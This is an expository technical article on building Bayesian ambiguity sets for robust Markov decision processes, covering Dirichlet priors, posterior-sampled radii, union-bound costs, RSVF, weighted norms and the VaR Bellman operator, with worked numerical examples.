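A planner who builds an ambiguity set from a posterior also has to divide $\delta$, here among all the state-action pairs. For each pair, the planner constructs a credible region for the transition probabilities, with levels high enough that all the regions together contain the true model with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018) gives a short version of this construction, and Petrik and Russell published the full version, with a proof, a year later. The planner chooses a prior, adds the observed counts, uses posterior samples to compute a radius for each pair, and solves the resulting robust MDP.

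### The prior for one state and action

Suppose that action $a$ in state $s$ can lead to $K$ successors with unknown probabilities $p=(p_1,\dots,p_K)$. A Dirichlet prior has a density proportional to

$$\prod_{i=1}^{K}p_i^{\alpha_i-1},\qquad \alpha_i>0 .$$

The prior mean of $p_i$ is $\alpha_i/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters. A larger $\alpha_0$ means a firmer belief in that mean. The simplest model gives every state-action pair its own independent Dirichlet distribution.

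If all parameters equal 1, the density is the same for every probability vector. Parameters below 1 make the prior sparse, meaning it favours vectors that put nearly all the probability on a few successors. This suits actions that usually lead to one or two states when the analyst doesn't know in advance which ones.

An analyst may also know that some transitions cannot happen. Behzadian and colleagues use the prior to rule these out, so every vector in the ambiguity set gives them probability zero. In RiverSwim, a benchmark with six states and two actions, their prior is a uniform Dirichlet over the reachable states only. Ruling out a transition requires a physical reason, not just its absence from the data. For example, a lift cannot get from the second floor to the ninth in one step.

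### Priors that share data between states

With independent priors, data from one state do not change the estimates for any other, so an untried state-action pair keeps its prior however much data the neighbouring states have. Behzadian and colleagues therefore consider hierarchical models more practical, since these can generalise even when there are far fewer observations than states. A hierarchical model might treat the probabilities of an unsafe outcome in different states as draws from a common distribution with unknown parameters. If many states have similar records, the analyst infers that the states differ little, and the data from all of them make the estimate for a state with few trials more precise.

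At the extreme, the analyst assumes that all states have the same unsafe probability. If ten states each have 50 safe trials, pooling them gives 500 safe trials for estimating that probability, and the 95% limit falls from 0.057 to 0.006. This lower limit depends mostly on the assumption. If one of the ten states had a risk of 1 in 100, the shared limit would be wrong for it, yet that state would still have had a 61% chance of showing no unsafe outcomes in its 50 trials.

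Parametric models use a formula to share data across states. Russel and Petrik wanted a full MDP with an informative prior, but found that standard benchmarks such as arcade games lack meaningful priors, so they used a model of an invasive species. The population grows by a factor $\lambda_t$ each period up to the carrying capacity, and a land manager can apply a treatment that lowers $\lambda_t$. In the version that Petrik and Russell describe, the state is the observed population, rounded to one of 20 values, and there are two actions. A few unknown numbers (the growth rate and the effectiveness of the treatment) determine all 40 vectors of transition probabilities, so every observation gives information about every state.

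The unknown can also be a type from a short list. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) keeps a credible set of the "threat prototypes" that remain plausible at each node of a mission. A fixed mapping turns this set into ambiguity sets for the transitions at that node. These ambiguity sets initially cover every transition model consistent with the prototypes, and they contract as posterior updates and pruning remove prototypes. If the real threat resembles none of the prototypes, the ambiguity sets may exclude the true transition model from the start.

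The later steps work with any of these models, because they need only samples from the posterior. For a parametric model, the analyst samples the parameters and computes the transition probabilities from each sample. Petrik and Russell mention JAGS and Stan, two software packages that sample from posteriors by Markov chain Monte Carlo. Successive samples from these chains are usually correlated, so 1,000 of them may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent samples.

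### Adding the counts

If the data contain $n_i$ transitions to successor $i$, the likelihood is proportional to $\prod_i p_i^{n_i}$. Multiplying it by the prior density adds the exponents, so the posterior is again a Dirichlet with parameters $\alpha_i+n_i$.

In Petrik and Russell's running example, an action has three successors with true probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The prior is the uniform Dirichlet(1, 1, 1), and the data contain 3, 2 and 5 transitions to them, respectively. The posterior is therefore Dirichlet(4, 3, 6), with mean $(4/13,\,3/13,\,6/13)$, or about (0.31, 0.23, 0.46). The observed frequencies match the true probabilities, but the prior pulls the mean slightly towards equal probabilities.

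For safety, the most useful property of the Dirichlet is that outcomes can be merged by adding their parameters. Merging every successor except $i$ leaves two outcomes, so $p_i$ has a Beta distribution (the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet) with parameters $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_0-\alpha_i$. In the example, the probability of the third successor has a Beta(6, 7) posterior. An analyst who cares about one unsafe successor can therefore work with a single Beta distribution, however many safe successors there are.

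### The limit after a run of clean trials

Let $\theta$ be the probability of the unsafe outcome, with a Beta(1, $b$) prior. After $n$ trials without an unsafe outcome, the posterior is Beta(1, $b+n$), whose density is $(b+n)(1-\theta)^{b+n-1}$. Integrating it from $u$ to 1 gives

$$\mathbb P[\theta>u\mid D]=(1-u)^{b+n}.$$

Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $u$ gives the upper limit

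$$u=1-\delta^{1/(b+n)} .$$

For the action with 50 safe trials, a uniform prior ($b=1$) and $\delta=0.05$, the limit $u$ is $1-0.05^{1/51}\approx0.057$. When $b+n$ is large, $u$ is close to $\ln(1/\delta)/(b+n)$, or about $3/(b+n)$ at the 95% level. Halving the limit therefore takes about twice as many safe trials, counting the prior as $b$ safe trials.

Raising the prior parameter $b$ by one has the same effect on the limit as one more clean trial, so an analyst who chooses a large $b$ is counting clean trials that were never run.

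An analyst can easily make this claim by accident. Suppose the action has 20 possible successors, one of them unsafe, and the analyst gives all 20 a uniform Dirichlet prior. Under this seemingly neutral prior, the risk $\theta$ has a Beta(1, 19) distribution, so the analyst is already 95% sure before seeing any data that it is below 0.146. After 50 clean trials, the limit is 0.0425 instead of 0.057, which is the same effect as adding 18 clean trials.

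The size of the effect depends on how finely the modeller divides the safe states. If a finer grid has 200 successors instead of 20, with one still unsafe, the limit after the same 50 trials drops to 0.012, even though the evidence about the unsafe outcome has not changed. Behzadian and colleagues used a uniform Dirichlet prior for Cart-Pole, a benchmark in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, with the states grouped into 200 cells. That prior may be adequate for comparing methods, but anyone making a safety claim would have to justify what it implies about each unsafe cell.

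A sparse prior can be even more optimistic. With 20 successors and every Dirichlet parameter set to 1/20, the prior mean of $\theta$ is still 0.05, but the analyst is 70% sure before seeing any data that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. After 50 clean trials the 95% limit is about 0.005, roughly a tenth of the limit under the uniform two-outcome prior.

| Prior for the 20 successors | Distribution of $\theta$ before the data | 95% limit after 50 clean trials |
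|---|---|---|
| 1 for the unsafe successor, 1/19 for each safe one | Beta(1, 1) | 0.057 |
| 1 for every successor | Beta(1, 19) | 0.0425 |
| 1/20 for every successor | Beta(0.05, 0.95) | 0.005 |

The first row avoids the problem because the analyst first decides what to believe about the unsafe outcome, then divides the remaining parameter total among the safe successors in any way. Refining the grid no longer affects the limit. Anyone who has to accept a guarantee can ask for the prior distribution of $\theta$, which is more informative than the word "uniform".

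### From posterior samples to a radius

A limit on one probability is enough when only one outcome matters. A planner usually needs a region for the whole vector of transition probabilities, because the successors have different values and these values depend on the plan. Petrik and Russell use a ball in the $L_1$ distance around the posterior mean $\bar p_{s,a}$:

$$\mathcal P_{s,a}=\big\{p:\ \lVert p-\bar p_{s,a}\rVert_1\le\psi_{s,a}\big\},$$

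where $p$ ranges over probability vectors. With $S$ states and $A$ actions there are $SA$ pairs, and the radius is the smallest one that leaves out at most an equal share of $\delta$:

$$\psi_{s,a}=\min\Big\{\psi\ge0:\ \mathbb P\big[\lVert p^\star_{s,a}-\bar p_{s,a}\rVert_1>\psi\ \big|\ D\big]\le\frac{\delta}{SA}\Big\}.$$

The ambiguity set uses the $L_1$ distance because efficient algorithms exist for the resulting robust MDPs. Its centre stays at the mean because optimising the centre as well would make the problem intractable.

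The radius has no closed form, so the analyst estimates it by sampling:

1. Draw $m$ probability vectors from the posterior of the pair. For a Dirichlet, draw one gamma variable per successor, with the posterior parameter as its shape, and divide each by their sum.
2. Average the vectors to get $\bar p_{s,a}$.
3. Compute the $L_1$ distance of each vector from this average and sort the distances.
4. Take the distance at position $\lceil(1-\delta/(SA))\,m\rceil$ as the radius.

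Behzadian and colleagues print the quantile in this form. The algorithm listings in Petrik and Russell and in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019) take the quantile at $1-\delta$, so a user has to pass in $\delta/(SA)$ in place of $\delta$. Passing in $\delta$ itself would be a serious mistake. If each of 400 independent state-action pairs has a 95% region, the probability that all the regions contain the truth is about one in a billion.

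If the state-action pair with the Dirichlet(4, 3, 6) posterior is the only uncertain one, its 90% radius is about 0.5. This is large, given that two probability vectors are at most 2 apart, but ten observations do not justify a much smaller radius.

With two outcomes, the ball reproduces the clean-trials limit. After 50 safe trials, $\theta$ has a posterior mean of 0.019, and the 95% ball has a radius of 0.076. The worst vector in the ball adds half the radius, 0.038, to the probability of the unsafe outcome, raising it to 0.057.

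The agreement no longer holds with more successors, because the $L_1$ distance sums the errors across all of them. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves that credible regions can grow considerably with the number of states. If the posterior's parameters sum to 100 and are spread evenly over the successors, a typical sample lies about 0.16 from the mean with five successors and about 0.34 with 20. Excluding impossible transitions therefore shrinks the region considerably.

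The same sampling works for other distances. Russel and colleagues apply it to weighted norms, which count errors in some successor states more than errors in others. The analyst only has to change how the program computes each distance, whereas a frequentist would need a new inequality for each norm.

### The robust plan and its guarantee

Finally, the planner applies the robust Bellman update with these sets until the values converge. This produces a policy and a robust return, which the planner can report as the claimed return.

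Petrik and Russell's theorem concerns the robust value function $\hat v^\pi$ of each policy $\pi$ and its true value function $v^\pi_{P^\star}$:

$$\mathbb P_{P^\star}\big[\hat v^{\pi}\le v^{\pi}_{P^\star}\ \text{for every policy }\pi\ \big|\ D\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The proof is short. By the choice of radius, each $p^\star_{s,a}$ lies outside its set with posterior probability at most $\delta/(SA)$. By the union bound,

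$$\mathbb P\big[p^\star_{s,a}\notin\mathcal P_{s,a}\ \text{for some }(s,a)\ \big|\ D\big]\ \le\ \sum_{s,a}\frac{\delta}{SA}=\delta .$$

Otherwise the whole model $P^\star$ lies in the ambiguity set, so by the containment argument every policy's robust value is at most its true value.

The proof holds even when the errors in different state-action pairs are dependent, so it also covers hierarchical and parametric posteriors. It assumes that the posterior is correct and the radii are exact.

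The theorem doesn't limit how far the robust return may fall below the true one. Petrik and Russell point out that safety alone is easy to achieve, because the return from receiving the lowest possible reward forever, $\min_{s,a}r_{s,a}/(1-\gamma)$, is also a safe estimate.

### What the union bound costs

Dividing $\delta$ by the number of pairs makes the sets wider and the sampling harder. The table shows both effects when $\delta=0.05$ and every pair has a uniform two-outcome prior and 50 clean trials.

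| Pairs | Share of $\delta$ per pair | Limit on $\theta$ | Clean trials per pair for a limit of 0.057 | Samples for 95% assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 50 | 59 |
| 12 (RiverSwim) | 0.0042 | 0.102 | 93 | 720 |
| 400 | 0.000125 | 0.162 | 152 | 24,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.000005 | 0.213 | 207 | 600,000 |

The limits grow slowly because $u$ depends on the logarithm of the number of pairs. Keeping the limit at 0.057 takes about three times as many clean trials per pair for 400 pairs as for one. This increase matters if each trial is expensive.

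The number of posterior samples needed for each state-action pair grows in proportion to the number of pairs. In a model with 200 states and 2 actions, about the size of the Cart-Pole grid, each pair may leave out one part in 8,000 of its posterior. With 1,000 samples for each pair, an analyst can at best use the largest sampled distance as the radius, and this is smaller than the correct radius with 88% probability. On average, about 0.001 of the posterior lies beyond the largest of 1,000 samples, which is eight times the allowed share. Over 400 pairs these shares add up to 0.40, so the union bound supports a guarantee at the 60% level instead of the intended 95%.

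To be 95% sure that the largest sampled distance is at least the correct radius, the analyst needs $m$ samples such that $(1-0.000125)^m\le0.05$, or about 24,000 for each pair. The analyst must then use that distance as the radius. At this sample size, the quantile rule gives the fourth-largest distance, which is too small about 65% of the time.

Even with 24,000 samples, about 20 of the 400 pairs will have a radius that is slightly too small. This does no harm, because the union bound requires only that the posterior probabilities left outside the pairs' sets add up to at most $\delta$. When each pair's radius is the largest of its 24,000 sampled distances, that total is about 0.017.

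Petrik and Russell assume that sampling error is negligible and draw 1,000 samples for each state-action pair. This assumption is reasonable for RiverSwim because about four samples lie beyond the cut-off. Behzadian and colleagues prove that their version is correct given "a sufficient number of samples" but leave how many are needed to future work. They also call the union bound impractical for large numbers of states and actions.

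The safety theorem requires only that the set as a whole contain the true model with probability $1-\delta$, so the analyst can also choose the radii jointly. The analyst samples complete models from the posterior, divides each state-action pair's distance from its mean by the average distance for that pair, and records the largest ratio in each model. If $c$ is the 95th percentile of these largest ratios, and every radius is $c$ times the pair's average distance, then 95% of the sampled models lie inside the set. A thousand samples are enough. For 95% confidence that the set contains at least 95% of the posterior probability, the analyst sets $c$ to the 962nd smallest of the recorded ratios instead of the 950th.

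When the pairs are independent, this saves sampling but hardly shrinks the sets. For 400 independent regions to hold jointly with probability 95%, each may leave out a posterior probability of 0.000128, compared with 0.000125 under the union bound. The gain can be much larger in a parametric model, where one wrong parameter puts many pairs outside their sets at once and the union bound counts that error once for each pair.

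The shares of $\delta$ don't have to be equal either, as long as they add up to $\delta$, and pairs with known transitions need none. Once the planner has fixed a policy, only the actions the policy takes matter, so the analyst can rebuild the sets for those pairs with $\delta/S$ each and recompute the claimed return. This is valid here because the dataset, and therefore the policy, is fixed. With two actions per state, rebuilding the sets lowers the limit in the 400-pair example from 0.162 to 0.150.

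### How improbable the worst case is

The true model lies outside the set with posterior probability up to $\delta$, but the true return is below the robust return far less often. A model outside the set may deviate in a direction that doesn't lower the return, or in a state the policy rarely visits, and it may have better transitions elsewhere that offset the worse ones.

The gap appears even with a single state-action pair. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* takes a Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) posterior in which only the third successor is bad, sets $\delta=0.2$, and obtains a radius of 0.277 from 100 samples. The worst vector in this set gives the bad successor a probability of 0.18. Under the posterior, the true probability has only about a 2% chance of being that high or higher, although $\delta$ allows a 20% chance of failure. Most of the excluded vectors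 differ from the mean in how they divide probability between the two good successors, which have the same value.

With many state-action pairs, the robust worst case also puts every pair's risk at its upper limit at once. On the route of ten actions with 50 clean trials each, the union bound raises every action's limit to 0.099 at $\delta=0.05$, so the worst case over the set is 0.99 expected unsafe outcomes. If the ten risks are independent, the posterior probability that their true total is this high is less than one in a trillion. The total's 95th percentile is about 0.30, less than a third of the robust bound.

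If instead the outcome depends on only one of the 400 pairs, there is nothing to sum across pairs. The limit for that pair still fails with probability 0.000125, because the planner allocated the rest of $\delta$ to pairs that don't affect the outcome.

In a parametric model, the worst case may be impossible, as it was for the floor of unknown friction. A rectangular set allows the invasive species to have a high growth rate in one state and a low one in another, but the model has one growth rate for all states, so that combination has posterior probability zero.

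Petrik and Russell's simulations agree with this. In RiverSwim, with a 95% guarantee, the robust return did not exceed the true return in any of 100 simulated datasets. A hundred trials are limited evidence, but by the formula above, the failure rate is below 2.9% with 95% probability, and the guarantee allows 5%. Russel and Petrik also saw no failures in the population model, even with a tighter kind of set. They attribute the absence of failures to the union bound, the approximate construction of each set, and rectangularity.

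## Shrinking the set while keeping the guarantee

A 95% guarantee allows the robust return to exceed the true return 5% of the time, but in Petrik and Russell's RiverSwim simulations, the robust return from a credible region never did. Fitting the set to the value function that the planner ends up using removes some of this unneeded margin, so the planner can claim a higher return from the same data and may also find a better policy.

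### Protection that a safety claim does not use

Suppose a set $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ contains the true transition probabilities $p^\star_{s,a}$ with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$. Then

$$\mathbb P\Big[\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}p^\top v\le (p^\star_{s,a})^\top v\ \text{ for every } v\ \Big|\ D\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

Because "for every $v$" is inside the probability, the bound would hold even if an opponent learned the true probabilities and then picked the value function for which the set gives the least protection.

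There is no such opponent. The planner computes a robust value function $\hat v$ from the data and the prior, without knowing $p^\star$, so for a single state-action pair it is enough that

$$\mathbb P\Big[\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}p^\top \hat v\le (p^\star_{s,a})^\top \hat v\ \Big|\ D\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

for this one $\hat v$. Petrik and Russell see two kinds of excess in a credible region. Its bound holds even for value functions that depend on the true model, and it covers all policies at once.

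The Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) posterior shows how large this loss can be. A single action leads to one of three successors, and then the process ends. The first two successors earn a reward of 0.25, and the third earns −1. If $q$ is the probability of the bad successor, the expected return is $0.25-1.25\,q$. Merging the two good successors gives $q$ a Beta(1, 20) posterior, so the formula for clean trials applies. At $\delta=0.2$, the upper limit on $q$ is $1-0.2^{1/20}\approx0.077$, and the exact percentile of the return is $0.25-1.25\times0.077\approx0.153$.

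The plain $L_1$ ball does much worse. With its sampled radius of 0.277, it allows the bad successor a probability of up to 0.186, so the guaranteed return is only about 0.02.

A far smaller set, containing only the vector (0.461, 0.461, 0.077), gives the exact answer. Its return is 0.153, and the true return is at least that high with posterior probability 80%. This guarantee holds at the required level even though the set almost certainly doesn't contain the true vector. The much larger set of all vectors with $q\le0.077$ also has a worst-case return of 0.153. It is a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) restricted to nonnegative probabilities that sum to 1. It contains 80% of the posterior probability, so it is a credible region, but one whose shape is fitted to these rewards.

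### Why a Bayesian can reuse the data

Fitting the set to $\hat v$ preserves the Bayesian guarantee, even though the same data determine both. Given the data, $\hat v$ is a fixed vector, and the quantile of $(p^\star)^\top v$ is correct for every fixed $v$. Searching over policies doesn't weaken the percentile guarantee for the same reason.

For a frequentist, the dataset is random and $\hat v$ varies with it. Suppose ten actions each have a true risk of 6% and 50 trials, and an analyst reports a 95% upper limit for the action with the fewest unsafe outcomes. If that action had no unsafe outcomes, the limit is $1-0.05^{1/50}\approx0.058$, which is below the true risk. An action chosen in advance has no unsafe outcomes with a probability of only 4.5%, so its limit is too low less than 5% of the time. But the probability that at least one of the ten has no unsafe outcomes is 37%, and the analyst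 will then choose such an action and report a limit that is too low.

The frequentist can correct for the selection in two ways. Dividing $\delta$ among the ten actions raises the limit after 50 clean trials from 0.058 to 0.10. Using half of the trials to choose the action and the other half to compute the limit gives 0.113, if those 25 trials are clean. The same problem arises when an analyst uses data to choose the shape of an ambiguity set. Behzadian and colleagues point out that their frequentist bounds require shape weights that are independent of the data, and report that using the same dataset for both the weights and the radius compromised the guarantee in their experiment.

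A Bayesian with independent uniform priors reports a bound of 0.057 on the chosen action's risk, with no correction for having used the same data to choose the action. If the risks came from that prior, the chosen action's risk would exceed 0.057 in only 5% of the cases with such a record. If all ten risks are in fact 6%, the Bayesian claim fails as often as the uncorrected frequentist one. Skipping the correction is justified only on average over the prior, under which ten risks would rarely all lie just above the limit.

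If the planner uses the same posterior samples to choose $\hat v$ and to compute its quantile, a milder version of the frequentist problem returns. As with a finite list of models, drawing new samples for the quantile solves this, and unlike running new trials, it takes only computing time.

### RSVF: touching half-spaces

Petrik and Russell's algorithm, robustification with sensible value functions (RSVF), builds sets that protect a short list of value functions. For each state-action pair and each value function $v$ on the list, it first computes a safe level for the expected value of the next state:

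$$g_{s,a}(v)=\max\Big\{g:\ \mathbb P\big[g\le(p^\star_{s,a})^\top v\mid D\big]\ge1-\frac{\delta}{SA}\Big\}.$$

To estimate it, the analyst draws vectors from the posterior, sorts them by $p^\top v$, and takes the value that only a share $\delta/(SA)$ of them fall below. (The paper calls this the $1-\delta/(SA)$ quantile, which is right only if the sorting runs from highest to lowest.) The safe level defines a half-space of sufficiently pessimistic vectors,

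$$\mathcal K_{s,a}(v)=\{p:\ p^\top v\le g_{s,a}(v)\}.$$

An ambiguity set is safe for $v$ at this level if and only if it shares at least one point with $\mathcal K_{s,a}(v)$. If it does, its worst-case expected value is at most $g_{s,a}(v)$, which is at most the true expected value with the required probability. Otherwise, every vector in the set has an expected value above $g_{s,a}(v)$, the highest safe level.

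The difficulty is that the right set depends on $\hat v$, and $\hat v$ depends on the set. RSVF deals with this by alternating between the two:

1. Start with some value function, for instance that of the mean model, and put it on the list.
2. For each state-action pair, find the smallest $L_1$ ball that touches $\mathcal K_{s,a}(v)$ for every $v$ on the list. Both the centre and the radius are free, and a linear program finds them.
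3. Solve the robust MDP with these balls, which gives a new policy and a new value function $\hat v$.
4. Test whether each ball touches $\mathcal K_{s,a}(\hat v)$. If all of them do, report the policy and its robust return. Otherwise add $\hat v$ to the list and go back to step 2.

In the first round, the ball has to touch only one half-space, so a radius of zero is enough. The robust MDP is then an ordinary MDP with pessimistic transition probabilities. Any point in the half-space can be the centre, but points far from its boundary are needlessly pessimistic, so an implementation should choose the point closest to the posterior mean.

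In Petrik and Russell's example with the Dirichlet(4, 3, 6) posterior, the value functions $v_1=(0,0,1)$ and $v_2=(2,1,0)$ have 90% safe levels of about 0.29 and 0.55. No single probability vector gives expected values at or below both levels, because if the third successor has a probability of at most 0.29, the other two have at least 0.71 between them, and the expected value under $v_2$ is then at least 0.71. The smallest ball that touches both corresponding half-spaces has a radius of about 0.16 and can be centred at (0, 0.63, 0.37). Its worst-case expected values equal the two safe levels, whereas the 90% credible ball, with a radius of about 0.5, gives roughly 0.2 and 0.3.

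The small ball doesn't contain the posterior mean, (0.31, 0.23, 0.46). This is harmless for $v_1$ and $v_2$, but it would be dangerous for a value function in which the first successor is the unsafe one, because no vector in the ball gives that successor a probability above 0.08, although its posterior mean is 0.31. The test in step 4 is meant to catch such cases.

The safety proof covers only runs that pass this test. When the algorithm stops, each ball's worst case for $\hat v$ is at most the true expected value with probability at least $1-\delta/(SA)$. By the union bound, this holds for all state-action pairs at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. When it does, the robust value function is no larger than the true one in any state.

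RSVF may never pass the test. Petrik and Russell suggest stopping after a fixed number of rounds and using ordinary credible regions for the state-action pairs that still fail. This changes $\hat v$, so the planner has to solve the robust MDP again and repeat the test for the other pairs. If pairs keep their credible regions once they have them, this ends after at most $SA$ repetitions. In the worst case, every pair ends up with a credible region.

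RSVF's benefit is hard to predict. Petrik and Russell note that suitable priors can make it arbitrarily large or small. In their simulation of a single update, RSVF failed at the intended 5% rate, while the credible region never failed. In full MDPs, RSVF never failed either, so it was still too cautious. Conference reviewers criticised Petrik and Russell's paper for not analysing RSVF's tightness or computing time.

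### Weighted norms and the span bound

Behzadian and colleagues keep the credible region and change its shape. Let $\hat z_{s,a}=r_{s,a}+\gamma\hat v$ be the vector of values that the successors contribute, where $r_{s,a}$ lists the reward for each successor. The *span* of an ambiguity set along a vector $z$ is the largest difference in expected value between two of its members:

$$\beta_z(\mathcal P_{s,a})=\max_{p_1,p_2\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}(p_1-p_2)^\top z .$$

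If $y^\star$ is the best return under the percentile criterion and $\hat\rho$ is the robust return, then for $\delta<1/2$

$$0\ \le\ y^\star-\hat\rho\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}\ \beta_{\hat z_{s,a}}(\mathcal P_{s,a}).$$

To see why, suppose the true model lies in the ambiguity set. In one update, the true expected value of any action is at most the maximum over its set, and the robust update uses the minimum, so the two differ by at most the span. Over all later steps, these differences sum to at most the largest span divided by $1-\gamma$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, no policy returns more than $\hat\rho$ plus this amount. The best percentile policy returns at least $y^\star$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Both probabilities exceed one half, so the two events overlap, and $y^\star$ cannot exceed the bound.

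A set can therefore be large without costing much, provided that it is narrow in the direction of $\hat z$. To get such sets, Behzadian and colleagues give each successor $i$ a weight $w_i$ and limit $\sum_i w_i\,|p_i-\bar p_i|$ to a radius $\psi$, where $\bar p$ is the posterior mean. A large weight keeps the probability of that successor close to its mean. The span of this weighted $L_1$ ball satisfies

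$$\beta_z\ \le\ 2\psi\,\max_i\frac{|z_i-\lambda|}{w_i}$$

for any constant $\lambda$, because adding the same amount to all the values doesn't change a difference in expected value between two probability vectors. With the normalisation $\sum_i w_i^2=1$, the weights that minimise this bound are

$$w_i=\frac{|z_i-\lambda|}{\sqrt{\sum_j|z_j-\lambda|^2}} .$$

For a weighted $L_\infty$ ball, which limits the largest weighted error instead of the sum, the best weights are proportional to the cube root of $|z_i-\lambda|$. The algorithm listing could mislead a programmer because it labels the two cases by the dual norm, so the formula for $L_1$ balls appears under $q=\infty$.

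The planner first solves the mean model and uses its value function to compute $z$, because $\hat v$ is not yet available. It then computes the weights from the formula, computes a new radius from posterior samples using the weighted distance, and solves the robust MDP. These steps are not repeated, so the procedure always terminates. The new radius is needed because changing the weights may leave more than the allowed share of the posterior outside the set. If the mean model's value function is a poor guide to $\hat v$, the sets will be wider than necessary, but they will still contain the truth with probability $1-\delta$, so the guarantee holds.

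The constant $\lambda$ matters more than Behzadian and colleagues suggest. They fix it in advance because optimising it brought no significant improvement in their preliminary experiments. For an unweighted $L_1$ ball, the bound is smallest when $\lambda$ is the midpoint between the largest and smallest $z_i$. In what may be the most common kind of safety problem, the successors have only two distinct values, such as safe and unsafe. They are then all equally far from the midpoint, so the weights are equal and the method changes nothing.

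In the Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) example, setting $\lambda=0$ gives weights proportional to (0.25, 0.25, 1), which Behzadian and colleagues use for this example. Setting $\lambda$ to the median, 0.25, puts all the weight on the bad successor. The table compares the resulting sets at $\delta=0.2$.

| Ambiguity set | Highest probability of the bad successor | Guaranteed return | Posterior probability that the true return is lower |
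|---|---|---|---|
| Plain $L_1$ ball | 0.19 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Weights proportional to (0.25, 0.25, 1) | 0.13 | 0.08 | 6% |
| All weight on the bad successor | 0.09 | 0.13 | 14% |
| Half-space | 0.08 | 0.15 | 20% |

Even with all the weight on the bad successor, the ball falls short of the exact answer because it is symmetric. It also excludes some vectors that give the bad successor too *low* a probability, and these use up part of the 20%.

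The published figures for this example are slightly too high. Behzadian and colleagues report a guarantee of 0.16 for their weighted set, and *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports 0.17 for the percentile itself. No valid 80% guarantee can exceed 0.153, so both numbers contain sampling or rounding error. With 100 samples, the standard error of the percentile is about 0.012, so sampling error could explain the 0.17. The 0.16 guarantee is harder to explain, because the weights and the radius of 0.1 printed with it give only about 0.08.

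### Taking a quantile at every update

*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* does without an explicit set. Its VaR Bellman operator replaces the worst case in the robust update with a posterior quantile:

$$(\mathcal T v)(s)=\max_a\ \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}\big[\tilde p_{s,a}^{\top}(r_{s,a}+\gamma v)\ \big|\ D\big],$$

where $\tilde p_{s,a}$ is the unknown vector of transition probabilities, distributed according to the posterior. The algorithm has four steps:

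1. Draw $M$ models from the posterior and start with a value of zero in every state.
2. For each state and action, compute the expected one-step return $p^\top(r_{s,a}+\gamma v)$ in each of the $M$ models and take the $\alpha$-quantile.
3. Give each state the value of its best action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values hardly change.

Unlike RSVF, this method always converges. If all the values rise by a constant $c$, every quantile rises by $\gamma c$, and higher values never lower a quantile. Each update therefore multiplies the distance between any two value functions by at most $\gamma$.

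Each update is equivalent to a robust update over the half-space of vectors whose expected value is at least the quantile. The half-space changes with $v$, so the planner does not have to fix a set before knowing the value function. In the Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) example, one update gives the exact value, 0.153.

The quantile level also needs less correction than in the earlier construction. For a fixed deterministic policy $\pi$, the bound can fail only if, in some state $s$, the quantile is higher than the true one-step return of the action $\pi(s)$. This error has posterior probability at most $\alpha$ in each of the $S$ states, so $\alpha=\delta/S$ is enough by the union bound.

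The credible regions needed $\delta/(SA)$ only because their guarantee holds for all policies at once. A planner who needs the guarantee only for the computed policy can also use $\delta/S$ with them or with RSVF. The reduction in set size grows with the number of actions. Inventory management, one of the paper's test problems, has 30 states and 30 actions. If every state-action pair in a problem of that size had 50 clean trials and a uniform two-outcome prior, the limit on each pair's risk at $\delta=0.05$ would be 0.118 with $\delta/S$ and 0.175 with $\delta/(SA)$.

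With 200 states, two actions and $\delta=0.05$, the operator still needs about 12,000 samples per state-action pair for 95% assurance, half as many as the credible regions needed. To avoid drawing so many samples, the paper offers a shortcut for normally distributed posteriors. The quantile is then the mean return minus $z_{1-\alpha}$ standard deviations, and the planner needs only means and covariances.

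This shortcut is risky for rare unsafe outcomes, whose posteriors are strongly skewed. In the Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) example, the normal formula is slightly cautious at $\alpha=0.2$, giving 0.143 when the exact value is 0.153. At $\alpha=0.05$ it gives 0.097, above the exact value of 0.076, and the claim fails with posterior probability 7% instead of the allowed 5%. At $\alpha=0.001$ the failure probability is 1.6%, about sixteen times the allowed level. Levels this small are typical once the planner has divided $\delta$ among the states.

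With plenty of data the posterior is close to normal, and the paper then bounds the loss relative to the best percentile return:

$$y^\star-\hat\rho\ \lesssim\ \frac{2\,z_{1-\delta/S}\,\sigma_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of observations, and $\sigma_{\max}/\sqrt N$ is the largest posterior standard deviation of any pair's one-step return. The number of states enters directly only through the normal quantile. Going from 200 to 20,000 states at $\delta=0.05$ raises that quantile by about 30%, from 3.5 to 4.6.

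### How much wider a credible region has to be

A single fixed set that gave the exact quantile for every value function would make the changing half-spaces unnecessary. The natural candidate is the intersection of the half-spaces for all possible value functions. Gupta studied such sets for optimisation problems in general. On a poster about their paper, Petrik and Russell cite Gupta's result that the intersection is the optimal set if and only if the quantile is concave in $v$ for returns, or convex in $v$ for losses. Many posteriors don't give the quantile this curvature, but normal ones do when $\delta$ is below one half.

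For a normal posterior with mean $\bar p$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the $\alpha$-quantile of $p^\top v$ is $\bar p^\top v-z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}$. The half-spaces then intersect in an ellipsoid centered at $\bar p$, with a radius of $z_{1-\alpha}$ posterior standard deviations in every direction. At the 95% level the radius is 1.645, regardless of the number of successor states.

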